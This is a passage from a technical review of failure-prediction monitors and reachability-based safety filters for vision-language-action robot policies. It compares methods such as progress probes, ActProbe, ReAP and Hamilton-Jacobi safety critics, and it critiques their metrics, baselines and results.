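which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the vectors at one layer of the vision-language backbone of $\pi_{0.5}$ and fit a linear map from the average $z_t$ to the target, $\hat\zeta_t = w^\top z_t + b$. The probe has about 2,000 weights. They trained it on 300 successful trajectories from six VLABench tasks, and on 360 demonstrations for a real Franka arm.

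If successful trajectories last $\mu$ steps on average, the expected value at step $t$ is $1 - t/\mu$. The score is the gap between the probe's estimate and this line,

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. With $\mu = 100$, a robot at step 60 should have 0.4 of the task left. If the probe's estimate is 0.7, the score is 0.3. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which never causes an alarm.

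If the probe's output never changed, the score would still rise by $1/\mu$ at every step, and the monitor would be a simple time limit. A baseline that uses only elapsed time is therefore essential, but Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report one. They do compare probes on different models' activations within the same monitor, which keeps the effect of elapsed time the same. The ROC-AUC was 93% with $\pi_{0.5}$, 88% with PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which $\pi_{0.5}$ is built, and 61% with Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge robot progress from video. The activations clearly affect the result, but the comparison can't show how much they improve on a time limit alone.

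### Results on seen and unseen tasks

To test transfer, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the monitor on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The test tasks were new to the monitor but not to the policy, which they had fine-tuned on all of them. The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent, first with all tasks in training and then for unseen tasks. LogpZO is an earlier method that learns which activations are common in successful runs. The last column averages the values for the six real tasks.

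| Method | Trained on failures | Simulation, rollouts | Simulation, steps | Real robot, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | no | 90.9 / 90.0 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 72 / 81 |
| LogpZO | no | 90.4 / 63.4 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 76 / 69 |
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 93.0 / 89.6 | 89.4 / 86.6 | 58 / 60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | yes | 92.3 / 85.9 | 85.1 / 80.3 | 59 / 51 |

In simulation, the progress probe ranks unseen rollouts about as well as SAFE-MLP, which needed 300 failed rollouts, but it is worse at identifying which steps come after the failure. LogpZO's fall from 90.4% to 63.4% shows the problem of harmless novelty more clearly than the *VLA-FAIL* tests do.

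The real-robot result is less certain. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 78% for the probe trained on all tasks, which would be the best of any method. But their six per-task values average 72%, below logpZO's 76%. They may have calculated the 78% by pooling steps from all the tasks. Each task had only 20 rollouts, half of them failures.

For an unseen task, the monitor also needs the usual length of a successful rollout. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues' earlier *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which has the same lead authors, assumes this length is known or easy to estimate. *Progress Probes P²* doesn't specify where the value for unseen tasks comes from. If it comes from successful rollouts on those tasks, they aren't entirely unseen.

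The earlier study also tested whether detectors trained on failures miss new kinds of failure. It corrupted the policy's camera images with noise, color shifts, blur or occlusion and trained SAFE-MLP on two types of corruption at a time. SAFE-MLP did no worse on the other two types, with a ROC-AUC of 89%, compared with 86% on the types in its training data. The progress monitor still did better, at 96%, without training on any corrupted images. However, all four types degrade the image, so they may resemble one another more than a spill resembles a missed grasp.

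Progress probes tend to warn late, because a stalled robot has to fall well behind before the score is high enough to trigger an alarm. With false alarms on 5% of successful simulated rollouts, the monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. SAFE-LSTM had caught 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points.

### Failures that stay on schedule

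A progress probe can miss a failure if the robot makes the expected movements on time, as may happen when it pours coffee beans into a bowl. When trained on all tasks, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 26% on this one, so it usually gave higher scores to steps where nothing had gone wrong than to steps where something had. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans cover so little of the image that the activations may barely change, in which case other detectors that use those activations could also miss the spill.

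Their own results suggest a different cause, since LogpZO used activations from the same policy and reached 74% on the task. The activations therefore probably contained some sign of the failure. The same kind of detector with features from DINO, an image encoder separate from the policy, reached only 42%. The progress probe may have missed the spills because the arm kept pouring on schedule. Oddly, the probe reached 84% when coffee beans were an unseen task. With only ten failures, neither figure is very reliable.

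The clearest failure that the policy and the progress probe share is that both can miss a change in the object named in the instruction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* changed the named fruit, for example from a pear to a peach, in the same scene, and the policy reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. In a separate test, swapping the noun hardly changed the probe's progress estimates. A monitor with this probe would therefore show the task nearing completion while the robot put the wrong fruit on the plate. The study doesn't report the monitor's alarms on such rollouts.

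This probe used layer 0, which by the study's definition comes before the language model combines the image and the words. A linear probe there therefore can't detect whether the gripper holds the fruit the user named.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe on layer 10, adding examples with swapped instructions for which the target was always 1, meaning no progress. The new probe's estimate stayed near 1 when the instruction named the wrong fruit and fell as usual when it named the right one. The policy's features therefore contained information about the mismatch, although the mismatch did not affect its actions. But the new probe tracked ordinary progress much less accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.33 instead of 0.95, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test it as an alarm.

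## Two monitors that do without the policy's features

If a policy's features lack the information a failure predictor needs, a better head won't help, but a different input might. Two monitors don't use the features at all. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's actions instead, and *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images passed through a separate encoder. Both groups also trained SAFE on the same rollouts, so their results show what a monitor gains or loses without the features.

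### Agreement between successive plans

ActProbe builds on STAC, which Agia and colleagues proposed in 2024. Like VLA-FAIL's consistency signal, STAC checks whether two successive plans agree over the steps they share. But it has the policy sample several chunks at every call and compares the two sets of samples. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

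Here $x$ and $x'$ are samples of the old plan for the shared steps, $y$ and $y'$ are samples of the new one, and $k$ is near 1 for similar movements and near 0 for different ones. Suppose a policy is equally likely to pass a mug on the left or on the right. A single sample from each plan will disagree half of the time, although nothing has changed. But the two sets of samples have the same mixture of left and right, so the terms cancel and the discrepancy stays near zero.

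STAC needs no training, but sampling takes time. Liu and colleagues measured 224 milliseconds per evaluation with 32 samples from $\pi_{0.5}$, compared with 67 milliseconds for an ordinary policy call.

ActProbe uses only the chunk that the policy outputs anyway. Let $a_{t+i|t}$ be the action for step $t+i$ in the plan made at step $t$. A chunk has $H$ actions of $D$ numbers each, and the robot executes $s$ of them before the policy plans again. The temporal consistency error (TCE) is the mean squared difference over the overlap, and the action chunk magnitude (ACM) is the size of the whole new chunk:

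$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t-s}-a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2}.$$

For example, suppose an action is one number, the gripper's sideways movement in centimetres, and the policy plans four steps and executes two. If the old plan was 1, 1, 2, 2, its last two values cover the first two steps of the new plan. A new plan of 2, 1, 0, 0 differs from them by 0 and 1, so the TCE is 0.5, and its ACM is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. If the arm swings back instead, with a new plan of −2, −3, −3, −2, the differences are 4 and 5, so the TCE is 20.5, and the ACM is about 5.1. But a gripper moving smoothly towards the wrong cup can produce the same low values as one moving towards the right cup.

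OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so its TCE compares each action with the previous one.

ActProbe's head takes two inputs besides the actions, although Huang and colleagues call it a pure action-space detector. One is the current step as a fraction of the time limit. The other is the written instruction, which a separate language model turns into a vector that sets the starting memory of an LSTM. The head has about 24,000 weights, trains on SAFE's labels, and uses a constant alarm threshold. Because it learns from outcomes rather than from pseudo-labels like FailureSpot's, it can also treat unusually small actions as a warning sign.

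### Early scores on unseen tasks

Huang and colleagues calculated the ROC-AUC from the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. They collected up to 50 rollouts per task on LIBERO-10 and on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. The table gives the results as percentages, first for seen tasks and then for unseen tasks.

| Policy and tasks | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | STAC-Single |
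|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 80.1 / 71.4 | 77.3 / 58.9 | 78.2 / 59.2 | 65.3 / 65.2 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 76.3 / 73.8 | 80.9 / 67.9 | 75.7 / 55.9 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 / 76.3 | 74.2 / 61.5 | 70.9 / 61.3 | 73.6 / 73.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboCasa | 70.0 / 73.8 | 73.7 / 71.0 | 74.9 / 73.1 | 62.3 / 66.0 |

ActProbe scores highest on unseen tasks in all four settings, beating SAFE-MLP by an average of nine points. Its lead is large for $\pi_0$ and GR00T but small for $\pi_{0.5}$, where SAFE-LSTM comes within a point. Even STAC-Single, which has no trained parts, beats SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks for $\pi_0$ and GR00T.

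Huang and colleagues argue that a policy's fused features "mix scene appearance with policy behavior", so a head trained on them overfits to the scenes in its training data. The drops from seen to unseen tasks fit this explanation. On $\pi_0$, SAFE-MLP loses 18 points and ActProbe loses 9. But Huang and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, for example by changing how a scene looks while keeping the movements the same.

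One of their ablations suggests that the cause is broader, and that any input that identifies the task may hurt transfer. When they added the gripper's position and velocity to ActProbe's inputs, its early score on unseen tasks fell from 73.0% to 62.6% for OpenVLA and from 73.3% to 68.9% for GR00T, and did not change for $\pi_0$. These six numbers don't describe the scene's appearance, but they can help a head identify the task. A feature vector with thousands of numbers gives a head many ways to identify it.

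The instruction also seems to account for much of ActProbe's lead over SAFE-MLP. Across five groups of RoboCasa tasks, ActProbe averaged 76.8% with the correct instruction and 67.3% without one, while SAFE-MLP averaged 65.7%. SAFE-MLP's average is lowered by one group, on which it scored 39.6%. Since the instruction contains no information about how a particular attempt is going, it presumably helps by indicating which movements are normal for the task or how often similar tasks fail.

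Because ActProbe uses a clock, it may be predicting failure partly from elapsed time, since failed rollouts tend to run longer. Over whole rollouts, it reached a ROC-AUC of 99.1% on unseen OpenVLA tasks in LIBERO-10, but a clock alone might do as well there. Using only the first quarter of each rollout reduces the clock's advantage, though a quarter of a long failed rollout still has more steps than a quarter of a short successful one. Huang and colleagues don't report a clock-only baseline.

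They also applied the simulation-trained monitors to 24 recorded attempts by a humanoid robot, 12 at each of two tasks. ActProbe was right on 11, SAFE-MLP on 5 and STAC-Single on 1. Although ActProbe beat the other two, it did no better on either task than the better of two constant monitors, one that always raised an alarm and one that never did. The better constant monitor would have been right at least 6 times on each task, while ActProbe was right 6 times on one and 5 on the other.

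### A re-test with the opposite result

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, which introduces VLA-TUG, found that SAFE does better than ActProbe. It trained ActProbe with the recipe from ActProbe's code repository and measured the early-detection area, on which random alarms at the first step score 20%. The next table gives this area for seen and then unseen tasks.

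| Setting | ActProbe | STAC | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with occlusion, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.3 / 26.7 | 33.8 / 36.4 | 74.1 / 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10 with occlusion, GR00T | 32.4 / 30.1 | 24.2 / 17.5 | 62.9 / 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 12.6 / 22.7 | 21.0 / 28.0 | 59.3 / 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new signature | 11.9 / 13.9 | 25.6 / 28.7 | 53.7 / 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 20.3 / 13.6 | 24.6 / 21.5 | 56.8 / 23.5 |

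ActProbe trails both SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM in every setting, on seen and unseen tasks. Poor transfer can't explain the conflict between the studies, because ActProbe roughly matched SAFE on seen tasks in its developers' own tests. The re-test's version of ActProbe may contain an error, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because STAC, which needs no training, also did badly.

The metrics differ. Huang and colleagues compare successful and failed rollouts over the same fraction of their length. The re-test counts detections only up to failure onset. A score that tends to rise with time does badly there, because its peak is taken over the whole of a successful rollout but only over the part before onset in a failed one.

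ActProbe may be especially vulnerable because it combines a clock with a constant threshold, whereas SAFE's threshold can rise over the rollout to compensate for a rising score. This vulnerability could explain why four of ActProbe's ten results are below 20%, but that is a conjecture. Testing it would require scoring ActProbe with a time-varying threshold or retraining it without the clock.

The two studies also have no combination of policy and benchmark in common. Both used $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, but Huang and colleagues ran them on RoboCasa and Podolinsky and colleagues on versions of LIBERO. ActProbe also had about ten rollouts per task on LIBERO-X instead of up to 50, although from many more tasks. Huang and colleagues found that ActProbe gained more than SAFE-MLP when they raised the number of rollouts per task from 50 to 200, so having fewer may have hurt it more.

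Failure types probably explain some of the gap on LIBERO-X. About half of GR00T's failures there involved the wrong object or the wrong destination, and a policy can make either mistake with smooth, consistent movements. But failure types can't be the only cause, because ActProbe also trails SAFE-MLP on the occluded LIBERO-10 tasks, where wrong-object failures are almost absent. The gap there on unseen tasks is 13 points for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 9 for GR00T. Detection rates for each failure type would show how much the types matter.

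SAFE also had better conditions in the re-test. It received separate averages for each camera and for the instruction. Podolinsky and colleagues chose among 12 configurations for it using validation rollouts, whereas Huang and colleagues used the default settings from SAFE's published code. These differences could have raised SAFE's scores, but they can't have lowered ActProbe's.

Both sets of results are compatible with the idea that actions help to rank attempts early on, at least for some policies, but are a poor basis for an alarm that must come before failure onset. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* fits the less favourable result, since its consistency check was near chance over the first five policy calls.

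### Predicting the result of an action chunk

ReAP, from October 2026, keeps the camera images and replaces the part of the policy that processes them. Liu and colleagues train it in two stages.

In the first stage, they train a detector that uses only the current images. A frozen DINOv2 encoder turns each camera image into patch vectors, which a trained extractor summarizes with 32 queries. Each query averages the patches with weights that depend on their content, so a small cue can count for much more than in a plain average. The 32 results are averaged into one vector, which a linear map reduces to a short vector $z_t$. A head then converts $z_t$ to a risk between 0 and 1.

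The target is 0 at every step of a successful rollout. In a failed rollout of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, the target at step $t$ is $t/(T-1)$. A failed rollout of 101 steps therefore has a target of 0.2 at step 20 and 0.8 at step 80. Like SAFE's labels, these targets require only the final outcome, but they assign less risk to the early steps of a failed rollout than to later ones.

In the second stage, Liu and colleagues freeze the detector and train a predictor. It takes the current features and the first $H$ actions $A_t$ of the proposed chunk, and estimates the detector's features after the robot has executed them:

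$$\hat z_{t+H} = z_t + f(z_t, L_t, A_t).$$

Here $L_t$ stands for the 32 query outputs and $f$ is the trained network. Training compares $\hat z_{t+H}$ with the features of the image the robot recorded $H$ steps later, and compares the risk that the frozen head assigns to $\hat z_{t+H}$ with the target for that later step. The predictor produces a compact description of the future image rather than the image itself. At run time, ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

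Like a safety critic, the predictor can compare different actions in the same scene. But neither stage receives the instruction, so if a scene allows several tasks, ReAP has no direct way to check whether the robot has picked up the object the user named.

### A separate encoder against the policy's features

The main measure is balanced time-weighted accuracy, or bTWA. Each detected failure gets a credit of $1-t/T$, where $t$ is the time of the first alarm, and each missed failure gets 0. The bTWA is the average of the mean credit over failed rollouts and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one at the start.

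The table gives bTWA and then balanced accuracy in per cent. Fast-WAM is a related kind of policy that learns to predict future observations along with actions. The last three rows come from a real two-armed robot.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP | ReAP, detector only | ReAP, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.622 / 68.7 | 0.671 / 74.4 | 0.701 / 77.0 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 / 86.9 | 0.750 / 83.8 | 0.780 / 86.5 |
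| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboTwin | 0.589 / 66.8 | 0.689 / 79.5 | 0.701 / 78.5 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.551 / 55.9 | 0.626 / 75.2 | 0.651 / 77.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, folding cloth | 0.624 / 68.8 | – | 0.603 / 71.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, stacking plates | 0.801 / 89.2 | – | 0.818 / 90.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, picking cubes | 0.572 / 68.1 | – | 0.718 / 80.0 |

The detector alone is the cleaner comparison with SAFE-MLP, since neither receives the proposed actions as a separate input. It does better than SAFE-MLP on OpenVLA and in both RoboTwin settings, and slightly worse on $\pi_0$. A general image encoder can therefore provide an input at least as useful as the policy's last layer, even though the encoder was never trained on robot data.

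But the two monitors also differ in how they process their inputs. SAFE-MLP receives one averaged vector, while ReAP trains an extractor over all the patches. When Liu and colleagues replaced the extractor with a plain average of the DINOv2 patches, bTWA on OpenVLA fell from 0.671 to 0.635, close to SAFE-MLP's 0.622. Most of ReAP's lead over SAFE-MLP on OpenVLA seems to come from the extractor. The choice of encoder mattered less, since CLIP scored 0.654 and three sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.657 and 0.672. In linear probes, DINOv2 features were also almost as informative as the best VLA features.

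The labels have an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues retrained SAFE-MLP with their rising targets, which improved its bTWA on OpenVLA from 0.498 to 0.622 but reduced its balanced accuracy from 79.7% to 68.7%. With its original labels, SAFE-MLP is more accurate than the full ReAP monitor, which scored 77.0%, but it raises alarms much later. Its mean alarm time was 93% of the rollout's length, with missed failures counted as 100%. Some of SAFE-MLP's accuracy may come from elapsed time. When ReAP's detector used SAFE-MLP's original labels, its balanced accuracy was only 66.9%.

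These figures weaken the claim that OpenVLA's features separate outcomes poorly. Liu and colleagues base that claim on a principal component analysis, which projects the features onto the two directions in which they vary most. Successes and failures overlap in that plot, but they also overlap in the plot for unprocessed DINOv2 features, on which ReAP's detector is built. Only the features produced by ReAP's trained extractor form a shared failure region, as expected after training on failure labels. Most of the variation in robot images comes from how the task looks, so two components can easily leave out a failure signal that a head could use.

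### What the predictor adds

Adding the predictor raises bTWA by 0.012 to 0.030 in the four simulated settings, and the full monitor beats every competing method there. Other methods sometimes come closer to it than SAFE does. On RoboTwin with $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, a novelty detector trained only on successes scored 0.667, compared with 0.701 for ReAP.

The extra detections also bring more false alarms. With each threshold set for a 15% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 62 of 75 failures in one run on OpenVLA but flagged 21 of 75 successes, or 28%. On $\pi_0$, it caught 51 of 60 failures and flagged only 3 of 90 successes.

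It is less clear that the gain comes from predicting the future. On OpenVLA, the predictor estimates the features only one control step ahead. On $\pi_0$, its bTWA was 0.745, 0.755 and 0.736 with horizons of one, ten and thirty steps. The proposed action may help mainly by giving another clue about the present, such as an odd gripper rotation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor needs the actions. When they replaced each action chunk with one from another rollout of the same task, bTWA on OpenVLA dropped from 0.683 to 0.618, which shows that the trained predictor uses the actions. But the error in the predicted features rose by only about 7%, so the current scene accounts for most of the prediction. Retraining with all actions set to zero gave a bTWA of 0.520. A predictor trained this way could score about as well as the detector (0.671) by leaving $z_t$ unchanged. The low score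 therefore suggests that training went badly, and it can't show how much information the actions contain.

ReAP may also have the advantage of earlier alarms. On OpenVLA, its correct alarms came on average 8% of the rollout's length before the labeled onset of failure, while SAFE-MLP's came 5% after it. Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, labeled the onsets, and Liu and colleagues describe these labels as approximate.

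On the real robot, Liu and colleagues' method clearly outperformed SAFE-MLP only on the cube task. They trained a separate monitor for each task and tested it on 40 rollouts. At the policies' reported success rates, about 10 to 20 of those rollouts would be failures, so one extra detection changes balanced accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points. The small differences on plates and cloth could easily be due to chance. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to each policy call.

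On unseen tasks, the separate encoder brings little benefit. With three LIBERO-10 tasks held out, ReAP's bTWA on OpenVLA was 0.568 (standard deviation 0.064), compared with 0.537 for SAFE-MLP. Both are close to the 0.5 of a useless monitor, even though the thresholds came from successful rollouts of the unseen tasks. Poor transfer therefore also occurs without policy features. This fits the view that scene appearance hinders transfer, since DINOv2 features encode a lot of information about appearance.

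ReAP transfers better to a different policy on familiar tasks. A monitor trained on OpenVLA's rollouts scored 0.746 on $\pi_0$, compared with 0.780 for one trained on $\pi_0$ itself. In the other direction, bTWA fell from 0.701 to 0.629. A SAFE head normally can't transfer this way because each policy has its own feature space. ActProbe can, and when trained on GR00T it reached a ROC-AUC of 58–70% on $\pi_{0.5}$, depending on the type of task.

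### How independent the two monitors are

ActProbe can't detect anything about the scene that the policy's features don't capture, because the policy computes its actions from those features, plus random noise in the case of flow matching. If the features are the same with and without the clear glass from the earlier example, the distributions of action chunks, TCE and ACM are also the same. ActProbe therefore has no evidence of a problem until the arm touches the glass.

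The actions contain no more information about the scene than the final-layer features do, so any advantage of ActProbe over a head on that layer must come from its other inputs or from being easier to learn. Its instruction vector comes from a separate language model, but neither action signal identifies the object the gripper is approaching, so ActProbe can't check the movement against the instruction.

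ReAP is more independent. If DINOv2 encodes the glass and the policy's features don't, ReAP has evidence that the policy lacks, and it could combine that evidence with the planned movement to warn before contact. To do so, it would need training rollouts with similar collisions, because it has no other way to learn that knocking over a glass is a failure. Liu and colleagues don't report testing this.

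ReAP would still share some of the policy's blind spots. It uses the same cameras, so an object hidden from all of them is missing from both inputs. OpenVLA's vision encoder also includes DINOv2, although its developers trained that copy further on robot data. If DINOv2 represents clear glass poorly, OpenVLA and ReAP may both miss it. ReAP can still recover details that OpenVLA's further training or later layers discarded. The $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ policies don't use DINOv2, so ReAP is more independent of them. However, its detector beats SAFE-MLP on $\pi_{0.5}$ but not on $\pi_0$, so average scores show no simple benefit from using a different encoder.

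Counting shared misses would be more informative than comparing averages. For example, in the OpenVLA run described above, ReAP's detector missed 30 of 75 failures and its predictor missed 17. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 7 of the same failures ($30 \times 17 / 75$), but they missed 13. On $\pi_0$, the expected number was about 4 and the actual number was 9. Both parts depend on the same DINOv2 features, which could explain the overlap, but some failures may be hard for any monitor.

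Huang and colleagues show a similar overlap between different monitors. In their diagram for $\pi_{0.5}$ on RoboCasa, ActProbe caught most of the failures that SAFE-MLP caught and some that it missed. The diagram doesn't include false alarms, so we can't rule out that ActProbe caught more failures because its effective threshold was lower. The result therefore doesn't show that SAFE-MLP lacked the information to catch the failures it missed.

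To isolate shared blind spots, researchers could start with pairs of scenes that differ only in one relevant object, such as the glass, and keep the pairs in which the object is visible but hardly changes the policy's action chunks. They would then train the same kind of head, with the same labels, on the policy's features, on a separate encoder's features and on both. The training data would need to include some collisions, so that a lack of examples couldn't explain why a head failed to predict them.

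Each head would get a threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate, and only alarms before contact would count. Suppose the rate is 10% and there are 100 collisions with objects that the policy ignored. If the head on the policy's features caught about 10 and the head on the separate encoder caught 60, the policy's features would be the likely source of the blind spot. If both caught about 10, a third head given the object's true position from the simulator could show whether the collisions were predictable. Repeating the test with an added camera would then show whether the encoder lost the missing information or the original cameras never captured it.

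## Safety critics that read a VLA's encoder

A robot can finish its task and still break something on the way. If a failure predictor is trained on task outcomes, such a rollout is labeled a success, and the predictor gets no training signal to raise an alarm. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, ran a scripted controller that moved a block to its goal in all 50 simulated scenes but hit an object it should have avoided in 76% of them. They also recorded 5,000 attempts by $\pi_{0.5}$ in scenes with obstacles near its path. The policy completed its task in 1,324 attempts, but about 570 of the 5,000 had no violations, so at least 57% of the successes included a violation.

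Putting the constraint in the instruction doesn't reliably prevent this. In one example, $\pi_{0.5}$ was instructed not to hit or grasp any object, but it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

A safety critic learns from safety violations instead of task outcomes. Tabbara and colleagues trained one on the frozen features of $\pi_{0.5}$ using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. A reachability critic estimates whether any policy could still avoid a violation, while the critics described at the start estimate what will happen if the current policy continues.

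### Safe now, but already doomed

The method starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in violations. For an arm near a wine bottle, it could be the distance between them minus a required clearance. The value of a state is the worst margin on the path ahead, provided that the robot acts as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t).$$

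If $V(s)$ is negative, no policy can prevent a violation, even if the margin is still positive. Three states are enough to show this:

- In state A, the arm is 10 cm outside the required clearance and moving slowly. It can brake and stay in A, or speed up and enter B.
- In state B, the arm is still 4 cm outside, but it is too fast to stop. Every action leads to C.
- In state C, the arm is 2 cm inside the clearance and stays there.

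State B is safe now, with a margin of 4, but its value is −2 because C is unavoidable.

Exact calculations of this kind are impractical beyond small problems, according to Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. They introduced a discounted version that a network can learn from experience:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

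Without the discount factor $\gamma$, the equation for state A is $V(A) = \min\{10, \max\{V(A), -2\}\}$, and any number from −2 to 10 solves it. With $\gamma$ below 1, there is only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the exact value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

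| State and action | Margin now | Exact value | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, any action | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B, any action | 4 | −2 | −1.4 | 1 |
| A, speed up | 10 | −2 | −0.26 | 5.5 |
| A, brake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the values still have the right signs. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the doomed state B gets a positive value, so a critic with that setting would accept the action that leads to B. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) likewise objects that some discounted versions change the meaning of the original value. Tabbara and colleagues started training at $\gamma = 0.5$ and apparently raised it to 0.99 later.

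### Overriding the proposed action

While the robot is running, a safety filter uses the critic to check the action the controller proposes at each step. The robot executes the action if $Q$ is at least a small positive threshold $\epsilon$. Otherwise the filter replaces it. In the example, the filter would reject speeding up in state A and make the arm brake. By state B, no action meets the threshold, so the filter has to override the controller while the arm is still 10 cm away.

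Tabbara and colleagues train a second network, the actor, to find actions with a high $Q$. When their filter rejects a proposed action, it samples 100 random variations of that action and, in one of the tasks, another 100 actions from the actor. The robot executes the candidate closest to the original proposal among those with $Q$ above $\epsilon$. If no candidate qualifies, it executes the actor's average action. This keeps the robot closer to its task than handing control to the actor does, but it takes about 220 milliseconds per step. The robot needs a new action every 50 milliseconds, so the simulator paused during the computation. Using the actor directly takes 43 milliseconds, almost all of it spent running the VLA's encoder.

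### From object positions to the features of $\pi_{0.5}$

In simulation, a critic can receive the full state: the position of every object, the robot's joints and a code for the objects it must avoid. This state isn't available on a real robot, so Tabbara and colleagues replaced it with the output of $\pi_{0.5}$'s vision-language backbone, which takes two camera images, the position of the hand and gripper, and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The backbone produces 968 tokens of 2,048 numbers each, and the critic receives their average. Because the sentence is part of the input, changing it can change the value the critic gives the same scene.

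They tested this on three tasks:

- In Safe Grab, the robot moves a block to a goal region and must avoid one or two of three objects: a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book.
- In Safe Wipe, it wipes a dirty patch on the table, with the same objects.
- In Stack Blocks, the sentence names the color of the next block to grasp, but the controller always reaches for the nearest one, which at the start is always wrong.

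In all three, a script that ignores the constraint controls the robot, and $\pi_{0.5}$ only supplies the features. The experiments therefore show how well a critic can judge safety from those features, but not whether it misses the mistakes of the policy whose features it uses.

The table gives results in per cent over 50 scenes. "Separate" means one critic for each object or block, and "shared" means one critic for all of them, which also takes the constraint as input.

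| Measure | No filter | True state, separate | True state, shared | $\pi_{0.5}$ features, separate | $\pi_{0.5}$ features, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, collisions | 76 | 48 | 46 | 56 | 46 |
| Safe Grab, success | 100 | 62 | 60 | 54 | 40 |
| Safe Wipe, collisions | 84 | 18 | 48 | 58 | 72 |
| Safe Wipe, dirt removed | 62 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Three blocks, correct order | 0 | 80 | 82 | 74 | 80 |
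| Four blocks, correct order | 0 | 92 | 94 | 50 | 64 |

The block results fit the theory least well. The margin in that task is negative until the gripper is above the right block, and the worst margin on a path can't be better than the margin at its start. The formula therefore doesn't reward the robot for moving closer, so it is unclear why the actor learned to do so.

### Features or training

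On Safe Grab, the arm collides in 46% of scenes with the shared critic, whether the critic reads the VLA's features or the exact position of every object. Most of the remaining collisions therefore can't be due to the features. Tabbara and colleagues describe one problem with how the filter chooses actions. When two forbidden objects are close together, it may steer the arm away from one and into the other. The features do seem to make the filter less selective. With the features, it overrides 18% of steps instead of 9%, and the success rate drops from 60% to 40%.

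On Safe Wipe, the difference is much larger. The arm collided in 18% of scenes with separate critics that used the true state, and in 58% with separate critics that used $\pi_{0.5}$ features. (The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without wiping, which also keeps collisions down.) The features may lack something the critics need, but unequal training could also explain the gap. The true-state critics got 8 million updates on batches of 512 examples, while the feature critics got 600,000 updates on batches of 64 and a tenth of the simulated experience. Training a true-state critic with the smaller amount of training would separate the two causes, but the study doesn't include that run.

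Tabbara and colleagues suspect that averaging the tokens loses spatial detail. In a separate test, they replaced the average with trained weights for each token. This raised the share of correctly ordered three-block stacks from 80% to 88%, but it left Safe Grab collisions unchanged and raised Safe Wipe collisions from 38% to 64%, so averaging is not the only problem. Averaging is also hard to avoid, because storing all the tokens for training would take about 740 gigabytes instead of 0.8.

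Some of the information the filter needs never reaches the encoder. When the arm and an obstacle overlap in the outside camera's image, neither that image nor the wrist camera's shows whether they are touching. Tabbara and colleagues call this the main cause of failure where the filter performs poorly. A different encoder given the same images would have the same difficulty, but adding a depth camera might help.

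Part of the loss remains when the input is perfect, so that part comes from how the critic and actor were trained. The additional loss with $\pi_{0.5}$ features could come from the encoder, the averaging, the cameras or the shorter training, and the study's results don't show how much each contributes.

### Named, combined and unfamiliar obstacles

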